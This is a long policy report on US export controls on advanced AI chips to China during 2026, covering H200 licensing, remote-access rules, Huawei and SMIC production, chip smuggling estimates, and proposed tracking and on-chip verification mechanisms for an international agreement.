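China still could not legally buy the best chips. In early 2026 the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's leading product, and by November it was two generations behind. A limit that rises with the frontier may satisfy those who want the United States to lead in AI, but it does much less to keep China from reaching a fixed level of capability. The 2022 rule stopped sales of the H100 but still allowed the H800, which had the same performance score. Washington therefore barred chips of that speed only from October 2023, and it opened the way for them again a little over two years later. If chips of that speed are enough for a dangerous model, the American rules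 interrupted China's legal purchases of them for about that long.

### Who wanted to sell, and why

Nvidia pressed hardest for the change. It took in $17 billion from China in its 2025 fiscal year, 13% of its revenue, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought the Chinese market for AI chips could grow to about $50 billion. Huang's public argument was mostly strategic. He said that the world's AI should run on American technology, and that bans give the Chinese market to Huawei and other domestic rivals, which can use the income to catch up. On this view, selling to China also keeps Chinese developers writing programs for Nvidia's software instead of Huawei's.

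Trump accepted the argument, though part of his government opposed it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended controlled H200 sales as a way to strengthen American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, opposed a bill that would have given Congress a say. The sales also gave Trump something to offer Xi while they bargained over tariffs and rare earths, and gave the Treasury a share of the proceeds.

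Huang's access to the president has since become an issue itself. A couple of months before the H200 decision, Nvidia gave $25 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. Huang confirmed the gift to senators in December 2026, The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reported. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the affair a corruption scandal. Trump also owns Nvidia shares, which the White House says outside institutions manage independently. Nobody has shown that the gift affected the decision.

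Opponents of selling H200 chips to China include most Democrats who have commented and many Republicans. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that the chips matter for the future of war. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) describes a January 2026 hearing at which witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI but warned that more American chips would help China's AI industry and army. China is short of computing power, and every H200 it can use eases that shortage, whoever formally owns the chip. The opponents also doubt that sales would make China dependent on American chips, since Beijing has spent years trying to replace them and can tell its companies to stop buying at any time.

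DeepSeek's plan to train its next main model on Huawei chips in 2027 gives both sides some evidence. It is the outcome Huang warned about, but it comes after DeepSeek had years of access to Nvidia chips. Other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, according to *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026). That suggests that dependence lasts for some time after the chips stop arriving, so opponents of the sales could fairly ask why new sales are needed to maintain it.

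Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, soon after Trump's announcement. It would require the government to notify Congress before allowing the sale of any chip at least as capable as the H20 to an adversary. Two committees would then have 30 days to review the licence and possibly block it, much as Congress reviews arms sales. Mast's committee approved a version in January 2026 that drew on technical help from the administration. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, supported it because he thought it would stop sales of the faster Blackwell chips. The bill had support in both parties but was still not law at the start of December 2026, so the policy has so far depended on whoever was president.

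### Licences for 879,868 chips

For most of 2026 the public did not know how many chips BIS had licensed. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). By 11 May, BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips.

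An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent by speed, so the licences covered chips equal to roughly 6% of the world's stock at the start of the year. Tencent could buy 150,000 chips, more than the 100,000 that Barnett gives as the upper figure for training a frontier model. Alibaba could buy 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the car maker BYD 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes work with the Chinese military, though the Pentagon added some of them only after BIS had approved their licences.

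Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it astonishing that companies on the Pentagon's list got more than 30% of the chips, and he questioned whether BIS had seriously reviewed the security risk. BIS replied that its rule added strict security requirements and that it had kept Congress informed of approvals and refusals. The January rule excludes military users but not every company on the list, so BIS could have added strict requirements while listed companies still received that share.

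A licence only allows a sale, and the committee's records list the entries as approved but not shipped. In February 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China. In May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy, but none had received any chips. Kessler said in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Sales then picked up. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, or about 2% of the company's revenue.

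Much of the delay came from Beijing. In January, Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research (Deccan Chronicle, *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, 2026, citing The Information). They were also considering requiring buyers to take a certain proportion of Chinese-made chips. By November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited by the Financial Express (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

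For most of a year, China's government did more than America's to keep H200s out of China, so 2026 is a poor test of what the loosening would have done. If Beijing had wanted the chips, Chinese companies could have legally bought several hundred thousand of them within months of Trump's announcement. The US had already ended its policy of denying China chips that fast, but the denial continued in practice because Beijing was protecting Chinese chip makers, which it could stop doing at any time.

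### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent time on chips it can't buy. It sends its data and programs over the internet to a data centre in another country, trains its model there and downloads the weights, so nothing that BIS had listed crosses the Chinese border.

The October 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it did not make clear whether a foreign data centre serving Chinese customers counted. BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover sales of computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but renting them to Chinese customers looked legal and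 was easier.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented chips could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investors' site that relays ABC News, reports the institute's estimate that China would have the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2026 and add about 1.3 million in 2027, with renting responsible for around half of the increase. The two sets of figures are consistent, but both come from one institute, and companies have reasons to hide their chip rentals.

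On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP), the capacity of about 750 H100s, to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit also applies to groups of linked data centres and to capacity provided through a middleman. According to the official summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule aims to stop such companies from training advanced models on American chips.

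BIS has no direct power over a data centre in Johor, so the rule controls the chips instead. A supplier has to find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. An operator that starts renting out more than the limit to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if it bought the chips legally years before. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. An exception covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, which BIS considers harmless.

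Sellers now also need a licence to ship any advanced chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or less favourable treatment under the export rules. The United Arab Emirates kept the privileges it had gained in July, and most applications for chips there have a presumption of approval.

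The limit is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips that the largest AI companies train on, but it is much less strict when judged by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. At a third of peak speed, 750 H100s perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. That is twice what DeepSeek used for its R1 model and eight times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. The rule appears to let several unconnected data centres each offer that much compute without a licence, and any company that could link them over the internet would have more.

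The rule also leaves BIS considerable room to change course. BIS will review applications for data centres case by case and has not explained its criteria. It approved 879,868 chips under this policy.

The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, so the United States now has no general export control on the weights of trained AI models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the change as replacing a worldwide licensing requirement with targeted controls.

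Companies may challenge the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had asked Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale adds that BIS now claims those powers without the act. According to the National Law Review, BIS also maintains that its 2023 wording covered renting all along. If that position holds, companies that followed the earlier advice broke the law for three years.

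### Nvidia's halt and the aftermath

The remote-access rule appeared in a week when the administration had reason to look strict. Huang had resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US officials suspect of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick was under attack because BIS had not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. BIS's press release described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Lawyers at WilmerHale took this unusual credit as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule.

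On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, but Beijing's import limits, the investigations in Congress and the small sums involved would each be enough to explain the halt. The licences had not changed. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he saw no need for more restrictions on older chips.

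Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after 11 days, with encouragement from Trump. On 30 November the company announced that it would apply the remote-access rule worldwide, require foreign firms that rent out its chips to use its location-checking software, and let the government decide which chips may go to restricted countries, according to an AFP report in Teleamazonas, *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). This was a large change for a company that had lobbied against such limits for years, although it came the day before House investigators questioned Huang. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and maintained that his company had never knowingly broken the rules.

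Several Chinese laboratories have already stretched the time between new models from six months to a year or more, according to the ABC News report. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress expects the remote-access rule to cut rented computing roughly in half, which would reduce China's expected growth in AI capacity for 2027 by about a quarter. Analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, expect a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips, as Huang had argued. Chinese customs had also been holding up 600,000 H200s, which the analysts discuss less.

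The United States may tighten the controls further. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on 29 November that it would do so if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China. Bills to put the controls into law have support in both parties, and the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. The data centres' 90 days end in mid-February 2027, and BIS has not yet explained what happens to operators whose licence applications are still pending then.

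## Who can make advanced AI chips

American rules on chip sales matter only while China has no other supplier, and a treaty could keep track of new chips only if inspectors knew of every factory that made them. Both approaches depend on how few firms can carry out each production step and how long others would need to learn it.

### From design to packaging

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia leads, AMD competes with it, and Broadcom helps large customers such as Google design their own (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). Design is the easiest step to enter because it needs engineers and software but no factory. In July 2026, Liang and Li counted 15 Chinese chip companies competing for production capacity at one manufacturer, SMIC (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*).

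A factory, or fab, then prints the design onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, layer by layer, using light. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, so more transistors fit on each square millimetre. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the Dutch company ASML makes most of them. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes, use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A fab without EUV can print a fine layer in several passes of a DUV machine, but this is slower and creates more chances for defects.

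Fabs that make chips to other companies' designs are called foundries. TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to TrendForce figures in Cnews.cz's *Vzestup čipů z Číny* (2026). A leading fab costs tens of billions of dollars, but a rich newcomer would still have to learn how to run it. Its engineers must tune the process until enough of the chips on each wafer work. The share that work is the yield, and it falls steeply with the size of the die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer:

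yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area of the die in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, a fab that gets a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone chip would get a 12% yield at the same defect rate on an 800 mm² die, about the largest a fab can print. AI chips use very large dies, so a fab that makes phone chips profitably may still be years from making AI chips cheaply.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory dies stacked and wired together vertically. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Packaging, the last step, joins the processor dies and the memory on a base with very dense wiring. TSMC does this for Nvidia's chips. Packaging is the step at which China is strongest, because foreign chip companies have for decades outsourced assembly to firms such as JCET and Tongfu.

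### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC makes most of the new ones. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production from the supply of memory, since every chip needs a known amount.

| Epoch AI's median estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing capacity, 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
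| Computing capacity, 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM (H100-equivalents) | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |

Huawei's output in 2026 is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's confidence intervals. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives similar figures of 5.3% in 2025 and an expected 2.2% in 2027. Huawei is growing faster than it planned, but Nvidia is growing faster still. In 2025 Huawei aimed to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips would take about 3 million dies, though many of these are smaller than the dies Huawei used before.

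Much of Huawei's output so far has depended on foreign parts. Huawei got about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, and Chinese firms stockpiled some 13 million HBM stacks before the American ban on selling them took effect. The Decoder, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the TSMC stockpile at 2.9 million dies. At two dies per chip, that would cover all the Ascend chips SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026.

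Of the 1.5 million chips in 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which Epoch AI thinks a Chinese company supplies. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. Even the 240,000 may be too high, because no Chinese company could make HBM in volume as of late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, the largest Chinese maker of working memory, had sent chip designers samples of HBM3E, an advanced type. Its yields were 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix, and it planned limited production by the end of the year.

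Analysts disagree about whether memory is the tightest constraint. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity would stop limiting Huawei by the end of 2025, because making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers out of an advanced capacity of 45,000, rising to 60,000 in 2026. Liang and Li, writing in July 2026, considered SMIC's limited capacity the more immediate problem. SemiAnalysis counted only Huawei's needs, while Liang and Li counted everyone who wants SMIC's wafers, so SMIC could have enough capacity for Huawei but not for China as a whole.

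The chips are also slower. Huawei's best 2026 model, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many operations per second as the H100 of 2022. Huawei has announced annual upgrades. It has moved the next one forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. But the first Ascend that should come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024 is due in late 2028. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips, with 8,192 in its newest system against 72 in an Nvidia rack, although links between distant chips can become congested.

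Software has been a separate obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's chip-design arm claims that the software barrier has fallen in the past 18 months, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. DeepSeek's planned training run on Huawei chips in 2027 will be a good test of that claim.

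The gap in output between Huawei and Nvidia could narrow by 2030 but probably won't close. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, which is 12 to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

These numbers are much less reassuring if the concern is AI reaching a fixed level of ability. The 240,000 chips with Chinese-made HBM amount to roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents, more than Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model. If Huawei can deliver them and a developer can get them to work together, one year's production with Chinese memory is already enough for one very large training run. Commercial users would compete for those chips, but Beijing could decide who gets them.

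### Controls on chipmaking machines

Banning the sale of a lithography machine has a larger effect than banning the sale of a chip, because the machine could print chips for many years. In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues presume approval for chip sales between member states but not for equipment sales, because they fear that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

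The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and extended the ban to the best DUV machines in 2023. Chinese fabs then bought as many of the remaining models as they could. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, and by one estimate the country's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

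SMIC uses such machines to make the Ascend 950, at a high cost. Industry insiders put the yield at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC takes three months for similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. Epoch AI expects one more improvement, of about 20%, by 2028.

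China is trying to build both kinds of machine itself. In July 2026 it began producing its own immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water to get finer lines, for limited commercial use (Li 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). EUV is much further off. In October the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source with an output of 15 watts and promised a commercial version in three to five years. The light source is only one part of the machine, and this one falls far short of commercial requirements. South Korean experts doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said that China had announced a DUV machine several years earlier, and he had yet to hear of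 any factory using it for mass production.

The next American step would be the MATCH Act, a bill that would bar toolmakers, including foreign ones, from selling China most of the DUV machines it can still buy or servicing those it already has. The servicing ban would probably have more effect than the sales ban. Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance the companies' yields would start to degrade within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein expects a servicing ban to backfire, because a Chinese competitor could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and learn from them.

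The Dutch government calls the bill's reach beyond American borders unacceptable, and the European Commission wants Congress to drop it. ASML earned 19% of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026. In early December Congress was about to decide whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

### Whether controls create competitors

A good deal of evidence supports the first half of Huang's argument, that the controls hand the Chinese market to Nvidia's rivals. Eric Xu of Huawei claims that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 36.1% higher than a year earlier, its profit nearly tripled, and its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, attributes these results largely to American sanctions, which leave Chinese customers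 with few other places to go. Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in their home market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the controls, however. SMIC also makes large numbers of ordinary chips for power supplies and other devices. CXMT earned $19.6 billion in nine months after a loss the year before, mainly because of a worldwide memory shortage. Beijing had been funding domestic substitutes long before 2022, and for most of 2026 Beijing itself kept the H200 out of China.

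The second half of the argument, that the money buys better chips, depends on whether Chinese firms can get the necessary machines and memory. China has moved fastest in the easier tools and in packaging, where most of the equipment for stacking dies is still free of export controls. It has moved slowly in high-bandwidth memory and in EUV machines, which it has been unable to buy for seven years. Xu admits that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China. Huawei has customers and money, so it would presumably sell far more chips if it could make them.

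Bans on chip sales give Chinese chipmakers customers, while bans on machines and memory limit what the chipmakers can sell them. Together, the bans are probably slowing China down for now, as Epoch AI concludes, although nobody can observe how its industry would have developed without controls. Over ten or fifteen years they could instead speed China up, because once China makes a machine that works well enough, foreign governments permanently lose the ability to withhold that kind of machine. For the 2030s, Huawei is betting mainly on stacking layers of processor circuits made with its existing machines, which would reduce its need for EUV. The first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030.

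### Following new chips from the factory

Having only a few factories to monitor helps a universal regime, whoever owns them. Barnett considers it much easier to follow new chips than to find those already sold. New chips come from a few enormous factories that cannot be moved or easily hidden, while sold chips may have passed through several resellers, and smuggled ones have no honest paperwork. Inspectors could also check factories' records against each other. They would find a discrepancy if a foundry reported fewer processors than its wafers should yield, or if a memory maker shipped more HBM than the declared chips could use, so a cheat would have to falsify the records of several companies at once.

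The Sophgo case shows the limits of counting chips at the factory. TSMC is based in a friendly jurisdiction and knew how many wafers it had made, but it did not know who the real customer was. Chips therefore have to be tracked from the factory at least as far as the first data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for controlling AI and finds that seven include a register of where chips are and six would track production, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

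Starting to track chips early matters because production is growing so fast. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026, 23 million H100-equivalents, is larger than the world's entire stock that January. If governments had begun tracking new chips then, they would have covered more than half of the world's capacity by December. If they started a year later, they would have to search for all of that capacity. Scher and colleagues suggest banning the production of new AI chips altogether if tracking fails. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories, but checking that a plant makes no AI chips is simpler than tracking millions of them.

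China's separate supply chain is the most immediate threat to this advantage. It adds few factories, and inspectors could count its chips too if Beijing let them in. Otherwise, outsiders would have to rely on estimates like Epoch AI's. Epoch's upper bound for Huawei's 2026 output, about 6% of Nvidia's, exceeds its median estimate by roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, a gap that could hide several frontier clusters.

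Cheaper training would also increase the number of factories that could supply AI developers, because a developer that needed much less computing could use slower chips from less advanced fabs, which are far more numerous. China, for example, makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics and are several generations too old for competitive AI processors. Barnett also raises the more speculative possibility of a new way to make chips without giant fabs, but he considers it unlikely soon because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

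## Tracking chips and checking their use

The best evidence on how many chips are diverted after they leave the factory comes from American export controls. Because smuggling is hidden, researchers estimate the total from court papers, journalists' interviews and online advertisements. A universal regime would face the same problem in every country, and it would also have to determine what the chips it located were computing.

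### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a statistical model based on smuggling cases reported in the news. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about a tenth of the training capacity that China acquired that year. CNAS also counted 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stocks implied a supply of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

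Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a further year and estimates a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity at the time and 3% of the world's. The total blends two estimates. The first, with a median of 530,000, starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and reporters say left legitimate supply chains, then discounts for false or exaggerated claims and scales up for undetected cases. The second, with a median of 700,000, multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells.

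The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it appears, because each range spans roughly a factor of ten and both estimates draw on some of the same news reports. Scaling up from known diversion to the total depends on Epoch AI's guess that about a quarter of diversion is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. Epoch AI based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

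Customs records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest prosecution, the difference would buy chips equivalent to nearly 200,000 H100s. But trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, for example when one country records where a product was made and the other records where it last changed ships.

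For a universal regime, the important number is how many of these chips one violator controls. Reporters found nearly a hundred shops in China claiming to sell restricted chips, and one seller described typical orders of 200 or 300. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about half a year, for $1.7 million. Chips scattered in such small lots are of little use for a frontier training run. However, the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, and nobody has publicly established how many buyers were behind them.

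### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed case

The US Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, accusing them of sending servers with $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI puts this at about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors specify only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but say that most of the front company's orders went there. Epoch AI therefore models the total that reached China as between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

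The other American and Singaporean cases are much smaller, ranging from 400 older A100 chips to about 10,000 H100s. The case against a company called Hao Global ended in a plea deal, which indicates that about 1,776 H100s reached China. When Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, the courts had not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

Enforcement has been poorly funded. In 2025 CNAS compared the $55 million BIS spent each year on enforcing export controls with the profit of about $140 million that smugglers had probably made from just three reported cases. It argued that a bigger budget would pay for itself, because several 2024 cases could each have brought fines of over $200 million. But fines can only be imposed on people and companies within American or allied jurisdiction, and reselling the chips inside China is legal there.

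Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, is a harder case to judge because it had a legitimate business. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. Nvidia says the data centres are genuine and that its staff visited them. The American and Singaporean governments are investigating, according to UA.News' *Study finds Blackwell traces in Chinese AI models*, which relays TechCrunch. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China, since they could be in a warehouse or with another customer.

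Inspections by the seller can fail even when they happen. One Chinese order for 2,400 H100s was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia, but Epoch AI lists the chips as smuggled.

### Registers and location checks

The Megaspeed inspectors could compare two totals, but the totals did not show where any particular chip went. A chip register would give every chip an identifier at the factory and record each move and change of owner until the chip was destroyed. CNAS thinks BIS could require companies to report every export, re-export and transfer of a controlled chip without a new law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates 20 governance mechanisms by how close they are to use, and places registers among those that need engineering work but no new science.

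A chip register depends on reliably matching each entry to a physical chip. Engineers could identify each chip by tiny, uncontrollable manufacturing differences. These are harder to copy than a serial number, but the security of this technique still needs research. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Barnett points out that governments may refuse to list the chips in their military data centres, or may stockpile chips shortly before a ban. Even a state that had registered every chip would have to convince its rivals that there were no others on its territory.

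Location verification, a technical check of where a chip physically is, could catch false entries. The usual proposal uses signal delay. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back, and the server measures how long that took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

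distance ≤ speed of light × (round-trip time − time the chip needs to sign) ÷ 2

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore 10 milliseconds after the server sent its request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Internet signals take indirect paths through slower cables, so the true distance is usually much shorter. Useful limits would require servers reasonably near the data centres. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could hold a key for signing the replies, so software might add the check to chips that owners already have.

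A quick reply proves that a chip is near the server that queried it, but a slow reply proves very little because the network may be congested. A smuggled chip may never reply at all. The method therefore suits owners who want to show that they are complying. To encourage this, CNAS proposes making regular proofs of location a condition of importing more chips. Investigators could use the chips that stopped replying to decide which exporters and buyers to examine. The import condition would have much less effect on an owner that already had all the chips it wanted. A well-funded state might also extract the chips' keys, and Ansari thinks that strong protection against tampering would need new hardware.

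The Chip Security Act would require location checks on controlled chips. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would give companies 180 days from enactment to add them, and would oblige exporters to tell BIS when they learn that a chip has been diverted. Nvidia has since taken a narrower step voluntarily, deciding in November 2026 to require foreign firms that rent out its chips to use its location software. It has also put its trade-compliance and national-security teams under a new oversight committee, according to The Indian Express. However, Nvidia has a conflict of interest as an inspector because it earns money from each sale, and a rival government would be unlikely to accept its word.

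### What inspectors can learn from outside the chip

Physical inspection is the most mature way to check a data centre. Inspectors can count chips and compare them with the register without new technology. But they cannot watch every site continuously, and a rack of GPUs looks the same whether it is training a model or serving customers.

Companies that rent out computing already record how many chip-hours each customer uses, how the chips are connected and how much data moves between them, because they need this for billing. Researchers have trained programs to recognise AI training from such records, and Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. If training runs are rare, though, an inspector using such a program would still get mostly false alarms. For example, if 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the program is right 95% of the time on both training and other jobs,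 it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested the program against operators who try to disguise their work.

Electricity use is harder to disguise at large scale. A regulator could read a site's power meter and estimate the maximum computing the site could have done. Infrared cameras can find undeclared sites by their heat. But climate models and molecular simulations also keep large computers busy for weeks, and no published study shows how often a power-based test would mistake them for AI training.

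Smaller clusters are also harder to detect from their power use. A utility would probably notice 10,000 hidden H100s, which draw 13 megawatts. A thousand would draw only 1.3 megawatts but could still exceed MIRI's training limit within two weeks. A developer that split one run over several small sites would be even harder to spot.

### Mechanisms inside the chip

A chip that counted its own operations would give inspectors a nearly exact total. The H100 already counts its operations, memory traffic and power use, but engineers designed these counters for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's control software. Ansari considers them suitable for domestic rules on cooperative companies but too weak for a treaty between rivals.

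Two proposed designs would be harder to cheat. In one, about 10,000 small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls logic that the chip needs to work. The blocks could enforce the licensed allowances that Aguirre proposes, because each stops working when the allowance runs out and restarts only with a new, cryptographically signed licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%.

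The other design places one extra processor between the AI chip and everything it communicates with, inside a sealed enclosure. If somebody opens the enclosure, the processor erases its secrets or permanently disables the chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker has to defeat only that enclosure. Nobody has published measurements of how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

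Both designs would let whoever signs the licences switch off another country's data centres. This is a serious political objection, given that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over mere allegations of back doors in the H20. Several governments could share this power if every licence needed signatures from all or most of them. This would give each state only partial protection, since the others could still shut down its computers by refusing to sign.

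Counting operations does not reveal what they were for. Under a further proposal, chips would save snapshots of the weights during training and store a short code computed from each one, so that any later change to a snapshot could be detected. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, ask the developer for the matching data and program, and repeat a short piece of the training on computers that both sides trusted. A mismatch would mean the developer had lied about the run.

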